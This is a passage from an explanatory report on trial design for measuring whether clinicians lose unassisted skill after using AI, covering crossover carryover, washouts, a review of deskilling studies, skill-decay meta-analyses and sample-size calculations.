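| Difference in totals, used to test for carryover | 3.4 points |

The test would detect the carryover of −4 only about a third of the time. When it does not, researchers use the crossover estimate, which is biased by 2 points, more than twice its standard error. A typical 95% interval would run from about 3.3 to 6.7 points, which excludes the true value of 3.

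A significant carryover test can also mislead. Suppose there is no carryover and the protocols are equally accurate, but by chance the group starting with AI-first has better clinicians. Its total score will be higher, which looks like carryover, and so will its first-period score, which looks like an advantage for AI-first. Researchers who respond to the significant test by using only the first-period comparison are therefore relying on it when it is especially likely to be wrong.

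Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that this inflates the two-stage procedure's false positive rate. With a correlation of 0.6, a nominal 5% rate becomes about 8.5%. Among trials in which the carryover test is significant by chance, about 40% will also show a significant difference between two equally good protocols.

Freeman concluded that the procedure was too misleading to use. Stephen Senn, who wrote a textbook on crossover trials, also advises against it. He argues that researchers should use a crossover design only if they have good reason to think the washout is long enough. A non-significant test for carryover is not a good enough reason, because the test could easily have missed a harmful carryover.

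### Why skill needs parallel arms

A washout period can remove only temporary effects on skill, so any lasting effect carries over into the next period.

Suppose AI-first permanently lowers unassisted accuracy from 75% to 71%, while human-first has no effect. Researchers run the same crossover but test clinicians without AI at the end of each period:

| Order | First test | Second test | AI-first minus human-first |
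|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first, then human-first | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| Human-first, then AI-first | 75% | 71% | −4 |

The average difference is −2, only half the true loss, because the clinicians who started with AI-first still had the loss when researchers measured their skill after the human-first period. A longer washout would not help, because the loss in this example is permanent.

In a parallel-arm trial, each participant keeps one protocol throughout, so carryover cannot distort the estimate, but the trial needs more people. With the figures above, a parallel comparison would need five times as many clinicians as a crossover for the same precision, or about three times as many if it adjusted for baseline scores.

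A crossover can still be a good choice for measuring accuracy with AI over a few sessions, when clinicians have had little time to gain or lose skill. The experiment with 30 physiatrists described earlier used one for this purpose. Carryover is still possible, because a clinician can learn a false rule from misleading advice in an afternoon. But a large change in skill is less likely over a few sessions than over six months of daily use.

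### An interval without AI is also practice

Researchers who use parallel arms might still want a washout before the final test. When clinicians lose the AI, they may do badly for a few days because the screen looks different or they keep waiting for a suggestion. Testing them a few weeks later would give them time to adjust.

A washout has the same problem as a run-in, because clinicians keep diagnosing patients throughout. Suppose the AI-first arm scores 71% on the day it loses the AI and 75% six weeks later, while the no-AI arm scores 75% both times. The first score might reflect a brief disruption, or the clinicians might have lost skill and rebuilt it through six weeks of unassisted work. Investigators who tested only at six weeks would find no difference between the arms and could wrongly conclude that using the AI had done no harm.

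A hospital would care which explanation was right. If unassisted work restores the skill, regular sessions without AI might prevent the loss. If clinicians only need time to get used to the change, extra practice cases may be unnecessary.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by randomising what clinicians do during the interval. Half of each arm could continue with ten trial cases a week, now without AI, while the other half received none. If AI-first clinicians recovered much more with the cases than without them, practice would be the likely reason. Similar recovery in both halves would be harder to interpret, because all the clinicians would still be seeing their usual patients. The comparison would also be imprecise: with 40 AI-first clinicians in each half, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.7 points.

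### Testing at withdrawal and again later

It is better to test clinicians twice, once when they lose the AI and again some weeks later. The first score shows how well they would cope if the AI suddenly failed. Even a temporary dip is worth measuring, because patients who arrive during an outage need care before clinicians have had weeks to adjust.

The hypothetical trial already has an unassisted test at month twelve. The researchers could then withdraw the AI from both AI arms and retest all three arms six weeks later. All clinicians would need the same access to reference works and the same number of trial cases during those six weeks, unless the researchers were randomising those cases. The extra test would require a sixth test form, and the six forms could rotate through six sequences, with 40 clinicians in each.

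The table shows how to interpret some possible gaps between the AI-first and no-AI arms. A negative number means that AI-first clinicians scored lower.

| Gap at withdrawal | Gap six weeks later | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | A temporary dip, or a loss that unassisted work repaired |
| −4 | −2 | Partial recovery, which might continue |
| −4 | −4 | A loss that lasts at least six weeks |
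| 0 | −4 | Recent help from the AI hid a loss at first, or different kinds of people missed the later test |
| +4 | 0 | The AI taught clinicians something that they soon forgot, or the no-AI arm caught up |
| 0 | 0 | No sign of an effect, though a small one remains possible |

Researchers should make the same comparisons for the human-first arm. If AI-first clinicians recovered from −4 to 0 while human-first clinicians stayed at −2, AI-first would look worse on the first test and better on the second. A hospital worried about outages might then prefer human-first, while one planning to stop using the AI might prefer AI-first.

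These patterns should be interpreted cautiously because each gap is uncertain. A significant gap at withdrawal followed by a non-significant one does not prove recovery, so researchers should estimate the change in the gap directly. With 80 clinicians per arm, a standard deviation of 12 points and a correlation of 0.6 between tests, that change has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The trial would have a reasonable chance of detecting a full recovery from −4 to 0, but it could easily miss a recovery from −4 to −2.

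Six weeks is an arbitrary length for a washout. A skill gap that remains after six weeks might close after six months, so a trial can show only that a loss lasted until its final test. Researchers studying permanent deskilling would have to test again later, but each further month without AI gives clinicians more time to rebuild their skill.

### When everyone follows the same order

Some studies give every participant the conditions in the same order. Anything else that changes over time is then confounded with the condition, however long the washout is.

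In *Bringing light to the reading room* (Joyce, Kassar and colleagues, 2026), four neuroradiologists looked for bleeding on 42 head scans, first in a bright room and then, more than six months later, in a dim one. Accuracy was 97.6% in the bright room and 98.8% in the dim one. The long interval probably removed most memory of the scans, but any skill the radiologists gained during it would have raised their accuracy in the dim room. Having two of them start in the dim room would have balanced the order with little extra effort.

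Order can matter even within one session. Haygood and Evans describe how Taylor-Phillips and others reanalysed six imaging studies. In the four that recorded times, readers spent less time on each case as they went on. Later in sessions of 60 or 100 cases, they also tended either to miss more abnormalities or to raise fewer false alarms. If the AI cases always came last, such changes would look like effects of the AI.

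A study described as a randomised crossover can still have a fixed order in one part. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, asked five cardiologists to assess 200 heart ultrasounds for a narrowed valve. In the first session, they read 100 without knowing about the AI, then learned about it and read the other 100 with its results. Four weeks later they read all 200 again, half with AI. Keeping the AI secret at first prevented the cardiologists from putting less effort into the unassisted cases because they expected help later, but it also meant that the AI-assisted readings came later on average.

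Reading time fell from 6.0 minutes without AI to 4.5 with it. The AI may well have saved time, but practice could explain some of the reduction. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists became faster as they got used to the study's software, although their accuracy did not change. The four-week washout in the heart study could reduce memory of the scans, but it could not undo the order of the first session.

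Agarwal and colleagues also used a fixed order in their third design, in which radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then the same 50 with it. They chose this order so that nobody could remember an AI prediction while making an unassisted judgement. They acknowledge that this design alone cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading a case again. Their other two designs, which randomised the order, helped check for such effects.

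The human-first protocol has a fixed order by definition. The FDA warns that people tested this way may record too little in the first reading because they know a second is coming, which would exaggerate the benefit of the AI. It suggests withholding the AI's output on a random selection of cases and revealing which ones only after the person has answered. In a trial of advice order, this would encourage clinicians to take their first answers seriously. But it would also change the protocol, because clinicians would no longer get advice on every case. Withholding output therefore suits a short study of accuracy better than a year-long comparison of skill.

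Giving everyone the conditions in the same order is particularly misleading when measuring skill. If a hospital tests its clinicians, gives them all AI for a year and then tests them again without it, a fall from 75% to 71% could reflect the AI, a harder test or a year of heavier workloads. Waiting six weeks before the second test would not rule out any of these explanations.

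## What tests of unassisted skill have found so far

Researchers have tested how well people work without AI after using it for between ten minutes and more than two years. Some did worse than people who had worked without AI, some did better, and some did about the same. Most of the randomised studies were short, and the researchers who followed people for many months did not assign AI use at random.

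### Lost skill, unacquired skill and reduced effort

A low score without AI can mean that people have lost a skill, that they never acquired it, or that they are not trying as hard. Suppose AI users average 71% on an unassisted test and people who worked without AI average 75%. Any of these histories could produce the gap:

| Explanation | AI users, before and after | No-AI group, before and after | AI users' later score if paid for right answers |
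|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | 75% → 71% | 75% → 75% | 71% |
| Unacquired skill | 65% → 71% | 65% → 75% | 71% |
| Reduced effort | 75% → 71% | 75% → 75% | 75% |

Here, deskilling means losing a skill or never acquiring it. It does not include reduced effort, although a doctor who misses something for that reason can harm the patient just as much.

The right remedy for a hospital depends on the explanation. Senior doctors who have lost a skill may need regular practice without AI, while students who never acquired it may need to learn the task before they use AI. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need an unassisted baseline, a comparison group and a test that gives people a reason to try, but few studies have all three.

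### Losses after a few minutes

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with 1,222 US adults, recruited online for sessions of about 15 minutes. Two experiments used fraction problems and one used reading questions. Participants in the AI arms had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, and lost access to it without warning before the last three problems.

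| Experiment | Solved after AI use | Solved, no AI | Skipped after AI use | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in problems solved was significant in all three experiments. The 17-point gap in the first is the least reliable, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control arm but only 6 of the 191 in the AI arm, which probably left more weak participants in the AI arm. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that people took before anyone had AI. They excluded 12% of one arm and 13% of the other, and the gap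 was only 6 points.

The extra skipping suggests reduced effort, especially as participants weren't paid more for right answers. But skipping cannot explain the whole gap. In the second experiment, AI users' skip rate was 3 percentage points higher, so they would still have been 3 points behind even if they had solved every extra problem they skipped. The same calculation leaves 8 points unexplained in the first experiment and 6 in the reading experiment. Careless answers could account for some of the rest, and so could practice, since the control group had just worked through a series of similar problems alone. Lost skill is the least likely explanation, because ten minutes is too short a time for adults to forget fractions.

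How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin at the AI company Anthropic. In the trial, 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. The task used a programming library that was unfamiliar to the engineers, so they had little relevant skill to lose, and the natural explanation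 for the lower scores is that the AI group learned less.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to AI while they practised mathematics. Students whose version answered homework questions did better in practice but scored 17% lower on a closed-book test in the same 90-minute session, according to a summary by Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*. A version designed as a tutor to guide students largely avoided this harm. The students were still learning the material, so their lower scores again look like a failure to acquire skill.

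The logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, provides weaker evidence. It randomly assigned 124 participants to cheap AI hints, expensive AI hints or no AI hints, and measured how many objects they placed correctly per minute in unassisted tests before and after the 20-minute hint phase. This rate rose by 1.95 in the no-AI arm, 1.66 in the expensive-hint arm and 1.32 in the cheap-hint arm.

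Everyone was learning, so the study gives no sign of lost skill. The ranking fits the idea that easy help slows learning, but the difference between the cheap-hint and no-AI arms could well be due to chance (p is about 0.2 on an ordinary two-sided test). Final accuracy was similar in all three arms, but the cheap-hint arm took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 in the no-AI arm. Of the 82 people who could buy hints, 33 never bought one, which would have diluted any effect.

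### Short studies that found no loss, or a gain

In 2024, Karny and colleagues tested brief AI help in a task where people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. According to Trattner's summary, the AI improved performance while it was available, but the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit afterwards.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found much the same with a newer model, GPT-5.5. They asked people who did not consider themselves skilled players to finish games of Othello, a board game in which the winner holds more of the 64 squares. The 111 players who had a chatbot with access to the best move averaged 27.3 squares, compared with 21.5 for the 100 players without AI. Both groups then finished two new games alone. The former AI users averaged 0.25 squares more than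 the others, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.1.

This result is more informative than many null findings because the interval rules out a loss of more than about 0.19 standard deviations, and the second fraction experiment found a loss of 0.20. A somewhat smaller loss remains possible. The former AI users also rated their own unassisted play more highly than the no-AI group rated theirs, although they had played hardly any better.

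*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants answered follow-up questions right after losing access to the AI. Less educated participants who had used it scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than less educated participants who had not, and neither education group showed any harm. The researchers describe this as carry-over rather than learning, because the questions did not require a new task that used the same skills.

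The clearest gain in skill comes from medicine. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, ran two experiments in which medical novices looked for lung cancer on CT scans. In one, some participants had AI predictions for the first 15 of 30 cases and none for the last 15. On those last cases, they were 10 percentage points more accurate than participants who had never had AI (interval 6 to 14). They raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers.

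In the other experiment, novices who trained with AI and then diagnosed alone were 3 percentage points more accurate than those who trained without it, but they seem to have detected a smaller share of the cancers, by about 5 points (interval 0 to 10). Their overall accuracy was higher because they raised fewer false alarms. A test of unassisted skill that reports only average accuracy could therefore miss a drop in cancer detection, which matters a great deal to patients.

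These novices learned from AI, whereas the programmers and school pupils learned less with it. He and colleagues suggest that this is because a chatbot's answer can be copied, while a probability of cancer still has to be weighed against the scan. That is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. The quality of the feedback may also matter, since the AI was effectively labelling examples for people who did not yet know what cancer looks like.

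The form of the explanation may also matter. A contrastive explanation gives reasons why the AI's choice is better than the one the person would probably have made, while a unilateral explanation gives reasons only for the AI's choice. Trattner reports that in a 2025 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, on recommending exercises, contrastive explanations led to better independent performance immediately afterwards than unilateral ones. Both groups had AI help, so the comparison does not show whether either did better than people who practised alone.

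*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to stop people handing whole problems to a chatbot. The feedback led people to ask for fewer answers, but the researchers did not find that they later did better alone than people who had never had AI.

### AI from the start or after reading alone

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment that came close to comparing AI-first and human-first protocols. In it, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test. One arm had an AI tutor throughout, another read alone for ten minutes before getting the tutor, and a third had only the text. Everyone then took the test without the text or the AI and earned €0.25 for each right answer.

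Students who had the AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above the no-AI arm, while those who had to read alone first scored 0.13 above it, which was not a significant gain. The researchers had predicted that reading alone first would work better. The gap of 0.21 between the two AI arms was not quite significant (p = 0.066). Students who had to wait sent a burst of long messages as soon as the tutor became available, while the others used it gradually as they read.

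This is some evidence that delaying AI help does not always improve learning, but it does not show that AI-first is better for skill. The students who read alone did not have to commit to an answer, and they had ten minutes less with the tutor. The students were also tested immediately afterwards. Yan and Trattner compared advice orders using tests two weeks and one week later, respectively, and both results were inconclusive.

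### Tests after days or weeks

Two randomised studies of undergraduates found opposing results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had supervised students study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those allowed to use AI scored higher on an unaided test that day and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so this difference is weaker evidence than the comparison between the randomised arms.

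In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic with or without ChatGPT. Dolan (2026) reports that students who had used it remembered less when tested weeks later. This study and Contractor and Reyes's both concern new knowledge, so they test whether people acquire knowledge, not whether they lose it. The results may differ because of how students used the time that AI saved them. Contractor and Reyes found that their students spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching for information.

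In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by an average of 21% with the chatbot's help. Unassisted accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start.

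The study had no group without AI, so the decline could have come from harder items or boredom with the task. Lost skill is an unlikely explanation, because participants began each session by trying to spot fake news unassisted, and their accuracy at this did not change significantly over the month. The drop appeared only in the test straight after the conversation, which fits tiredness or reduced effort better.

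Participants had to record a judgement before the chatbot replied, so this was a human-first protocol. If the chatbot caused the decline, answering first did not prevent it. There was no AI-first arm, so it is unknown whether seeing the chatbot's reply first would have been worse.

In the longest of the experiments, Poulidis and colleagues gave 216 chess club members 12 weeks of training at home, as Glessmer (2026) describes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. Everyone received automatic tips at critical moments, and one group could also ask the AI to reveal the best move. Knowledge at Wharton reports gains of 30% for players who could ask for help and 64% for those who could not. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the players who could ask for help knew they relied on the AI too much but used it more and more.

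Both groups improved, so this result reflects skill that people did not gain rather than skill they lost. It is also a reason for caution in trials that include an arm with AI on demand, because people may not limit their own use well. Everyone had some AI help, so the experiment cannot show whether either group learned less than it would have without AI.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill among professionals comes from a Polish study (Budzyń et al., 2025) of doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Their clinics introduced an AI system that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, but it was available only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in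 the three months after.

HMP Global Learning Network reports a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the 6-percentage-point fall. In an analysis that adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the doctors had been exposed to AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises several objections that critics have raised. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled.

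Other researchers accept the fall but interpret it differently. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest "skill reallocation", in which doctors may practise spotting growths less and attend more to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published alongside, point to an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on, which may mean that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching.

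In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials with proper control conditions. They also point out that deskilling could distort trials of AI. If doctors who use AI on some patients become worse on the others, the AI will appear more helpful than it is. The same problem arises when a trial of advice order assigns single cases.

Doctors with this much experience already had the skill, so a real fall must reflect lost skill or reduced effort. The study cannot separate the two. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less motivated and focused without AI, which is closer to reduced effort. Reduced effort also seems more likely than experts losing, within three months, their ability to recognise adenomas.

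A Norwegian study with one of the same researchers, Yuichi Mori, found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. Each of these three phases took months, and each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies per phase. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

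| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but Pedersen and colleagues' analysis, which allows for differences between doctors, shows almost no change in their detection rates from before AI to afterwards. The overall average stayed up by more than half of the gain because the doctors who found more polyps did more of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average detection rates, did only 14 to 25 each. If every doctor had gone back to exactly their rate before AI, the average in that phase would still have been 35.8%.

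The experienced doctors are the better comparison with the Polish study. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that means a later rate between about 23% and 31%. A loss of 5 points is therefore still possible, and the two studies conflict less than they appear to. The AI also did not improve these doctors' detection while they had it, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

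Neither study had a group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so other changes over time could have hidden a loss of skill or been mistaken for one.

### Thirty months of homework

Strömberg and colleagues had data on 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county. Over 30 months, the share who used generative AI rose from almost zero to about 80%. Six months after pupils started using it, their homework scores were 18% higher and each assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

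The harm to entrance exam scores built up more slowly, over about two years, and reached 18% on the college entrance exam and 24% on the high school entrance exam. Even the fall in monthly exam scores was small in the first month of AI use. If the estimates are right, an experiment that ends after one session could miss most of the effect.

These figures come from a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in adopters' scores with the change in other pupils' scores over the same period. If adopters' scores fall from 100 to 90 while those of pupils who never use AI rise from 100 to 105, the estimated effect is −10 − 5 = −15. Comparing changes removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one having better pupils. The estimate is correct only if both groups' scores would have changed equally without AI.

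That assumption could easily fail. A pupil who is losing interest in school may turn to AI for homework, and her exam scores would have dropped anyway. By the end, the comparison group was the unusual fifth of pupils who said they had never used AI. Pupils also reported from memory when they had started using it, although teachers told them to check when they had registered their accounts. The size of the estimate is another reason for caution, because a 20% fall equals 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for education. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging over many subjects makes the spread of scores unusually narrow, and that the effect within single subjects is about half as large.

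The pattern of homework times supports a causal explanation. About 81% of AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI, and most of the harm was among these users. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little, even though their earlier achievement had been similar. This suggests that pupils who let AI do their homework did not learn the skills it was meant to teach. Some forgetting may also have contributed to the fall in entrance exam scores, since those exams cover years of work.

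### Which studies are randomised and which are long

The table arranges the main studies by how long people used AI. "At once" means that the test came in the same session.

| Study | AI use | Test without AI | Randomised against no AI? | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | About 10 minutes | At once | Yes | Worse | Reduced effort, less practice |
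| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | Up to 20 minutes | At once | Yes | Unclear | Unacquired skill, if real |
| Fischer and colleagues | 15 or 25 minutes | At once | Yes | Better with AI throughout | Skill gained |
| Shen and Tamkin | One coding task | At once | Yes | Worse | Unacquired skill |
| Li and colleagues | One game | At once | Separate no-AI group | No clear difference | – |
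| He and colleagues | 15 scans | At once | Yes | Better | Skill gained |
| Bastani and colleagues | 90-minute sessions | At once | Yes | Worse | Unacquired skill |
| Contractor and Reyes | One assignment | At once and a week later | Yes | Better | Skill gained |
| Barcaui | Studying one subject | Weeks later | Yes | Worse | Unacquired skill |
| Rani and colleagues | Three sessions in four weeks | At once | No | Worse by week 4 | Perhaps reduced effort |
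| Poulidis and colleagues | 12 weeks | After training | No, both groups had AI | Worse with AI on demand | Unacquired skill |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Three months | On days without AI | No | Worse | Lost skill or reduced effort |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Months | In the months after removal | No | No clear change | – |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Up to 30 months | School exams | No | Worse | Unacquired skill |

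No study in the table both randomised people to AI or no AI and had the AI group use it for months. The chess experiment comes closest, but it lasted 12 weeks and compared two kinds of AI help. None of the studies compared AI-first with human-first protocols over months either.

The randomised studies also provide little evidence about people who are already good at their jobs. In nearly all of them, participants had to learn something new. The fraction experiments did test an old skill, but they were too short for anyone to forget it. Only the two colonoscopy studies followed experienced professionals for months, and neither had a control group. It is reasonable to worry that the senior clinicians in the hypothetical trial would lose skill, but nobody has yet tested this properly.

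## Why gradual loss takes months to detect

Nobody has measured how quickly experienced clinicians lose skill when they use AI every week. The speed matters for trial design, because a slow loss has to build up before researchers can distinguish it from chance variation in test scores. The nearest evidence comes from people who stopped using a skill altogether, and from airline pilots who leave much of the flying to automation.

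### How fast unused skills fade

Studies usually express skill decay in standard deviations of people's scores. In the hypothetical trial of 240 clinicians, the standard deviation is 12 points, so a loss of half a standard deviation would be 6 points.

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, collected 189 results from 53 articles, most of them about laboratory tasks. In each study, people learned something, stopped practising and took a test later. The analysis by length of interval used 178 of the results:

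| Time without practice | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 |

The rows come from different studies with different tasks, so the figures don't trace one person's decline. This is probably why people lost more after one to two weeks than after six months to a year. The last row is based on only three results.

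In their abstract, Arthur and colleagues report a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, slightly more than in their table. A person who drops that far from the average ends up below about 92% of the group's earlier scores. For clinicians who average 75%, that would be a fall to about 58%. Arthur and colleagues understate the loss when they interpret it as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level.

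A much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), fitted a straight line to 1,344 results. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and after about six and a half months people had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training. Speed declined more slowly, with half the gain gone after about 13 months. In the hypothetical trial, the monthly fall in accuracy would be about 1 point.

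That rate is a rough estimate. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation with an earlier version of the analysis, gives an interval of 0.06 to 0.10 for accuracy. The results still varied widely after Tatel allowed for time, and only 14 of the 493 retention intervals were longer than a year. A curve fitted the accuracy results better than a straight line, but Tatel rejected it because it implied that unused skills sometimes improve. An older meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between loss and time.

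Clinicians who use AI would probably lose skill more slowly than 1 point a month. They still see patients and think about diagnoses, and Tatel found that people with occasional chances to perform a task kept their accuracy better. Real-world skills also lasted longer than laboratory ones. But both Tatel's analysis and the 2025 one cover only skills with a physical component, such as resuscitation or surgery, and mental skills may fade faster.

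### Manual and mental skills in the cockpit

Pilots are a closer comparison in one respect, because they keep working while automation does much of the task. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. They had flown almost 18,000 hours on average.

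The 16 pilots' manual skills were mostly intact. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows a pilot how to move the controls, switched off. When the pilots flew towards an airport with both off, they strayed from their course on 1 of 48 assignments, from their speed on 7 and from their altitude on 5. With full automation the figures were 0, 4 and 1, and the differences were not significant.

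Navigation went much worse. None of the pilots practised navigating without the computer that plans and tracks the route. When they had to, seven of the 16 were at least 2 nautical miles off in locating the point where a pilot who cannot land must break off the approach. Six then failed to fly the published heading, and only one completed the exercise without an error.

This result is discouraging for clinicians, because diagnosis seems more like navigation than steering. It agrees with a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills remained good, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly. Arthur and colleagues likewise found a larger average loss for cognitive tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than for physical ones (0.75).

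However, Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group, so they cannot show that the pilots had ever navigated better, let alone how quickly they got worse. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following the automation closely may therefore help to preserve skill, which would favour a human-first protocol, but a correlation from 16 pilots is weak evidence.

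### How many clinicians it takes to see a slow decline

Suppose each clinician's unassisted skill changes in a straight line, but at her own rate. A simulation study of trials that compare rates of change, *How important is the linearity assumption in a sample size calculation*, sets out the usual model:

score = β₀ + β₁t + γ × arm × t + u₀ + u₁t + e

Here t is the number of months since the start, and "arm" is 1 for AI-first and 0 for no AI. The average starting score is β₀, the average monthly change without AI is β₁, and γ is the extra monthly change under AI-first. A clinician's starting score and monthly change differ from the average by u₀ and u₁, and e is the random variation in her score on a particular test.

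Ard and Edland published a formula in 2011 for the number of participants this model requires. *Minimising sample size across analysis strategies in preclinical research* (2026) uses it to plan studies of tumour growth, but it works equally well for skill:

n per arm = 2(z₁ + z₂)² × [σ_b² + σ_e² ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²] ÷ δ²

- δ is the difference in average slope between the arms, or the size of γ.
- z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
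- σ_b is the standard deviation of clinicians' own slopes within an arm.
- σ_e is the standard deviation of the luck in one test score.
- Σ(t − t̄)² measures how spread out the tests are. Subtract the average test time, t̄, from the time of each test, square the results and add them up.

Let δ be 1 point a month, the rate from the 2025 meta-analysis, and σ_b also be 1 point a month. Each test has 40 cases, and clinicians get about 75% right. If luck on individual cases is the only source of random variation, σ_e² is 75 × 25 ÷ 40, or 46.9, and σ_e is about 6.8 points.

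In a two-month trial with tests at months 0, 1 and 2, the spread is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2:

n = 15.7 × (1 + 46.9 ÷ 2) ÷ 1² ≈ 384 per arm

In a six-month trial with tests at months 0, 3 and 6, the spread is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18:

n = 15.7 × (1 + 46.9 ÷ 18) ÷ 1² ≈ 57 per arm

After two months, the arms differ by only 2 points, while chance alone gives the change in one clinician's score a standard deviation of 9.7 points. After six months, the variation due to chance is the same, but the arms differ by 6 points. Tripling the length of the trial therefore cuts the required sample by 85%.

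More testing can partly make up for a shorter trial. With 80 cases per test, the two-month trial would need about 200 clinicians per arm. Grouping the tests at the start and end also reduces the number of clinicians needed. Over six months, five evenly spaced tests would require 49 clinicians per arm, but four tests, two at the start and two at the end, would require only 37. The middle one of three evenly spaced tests does not make the slope more precise, because it adds nothing to the spread of test times, but it helps show whether the decline is a straight line.

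### When a longer trial stops helping

Extending the trial reduces only the part of the formula that comes from luck in the tests. Clinicians' own slopes would differ even if the tests were perfect:

| Length, with three tests | Contribution of test luck | Contribution of clinicians' own slopes | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 23.4 | 1 | 384 |
| 3 months | 10.4 | 1 | 180 |
| 6 months | 2.6 | 1 | 57 |
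| 12 months | 0.65 | 1 | 26 |
| 24 months | 0.16 | 1 | 19 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 16 |

The two contributions to the uncertainty are equal at about 10 months. After that, most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people, and the way to reduce it is to recruit more of them. Extending the trial from 12 months to 24 would reduce the number of clinicians needed by only seven per arm and delay the result by a year.

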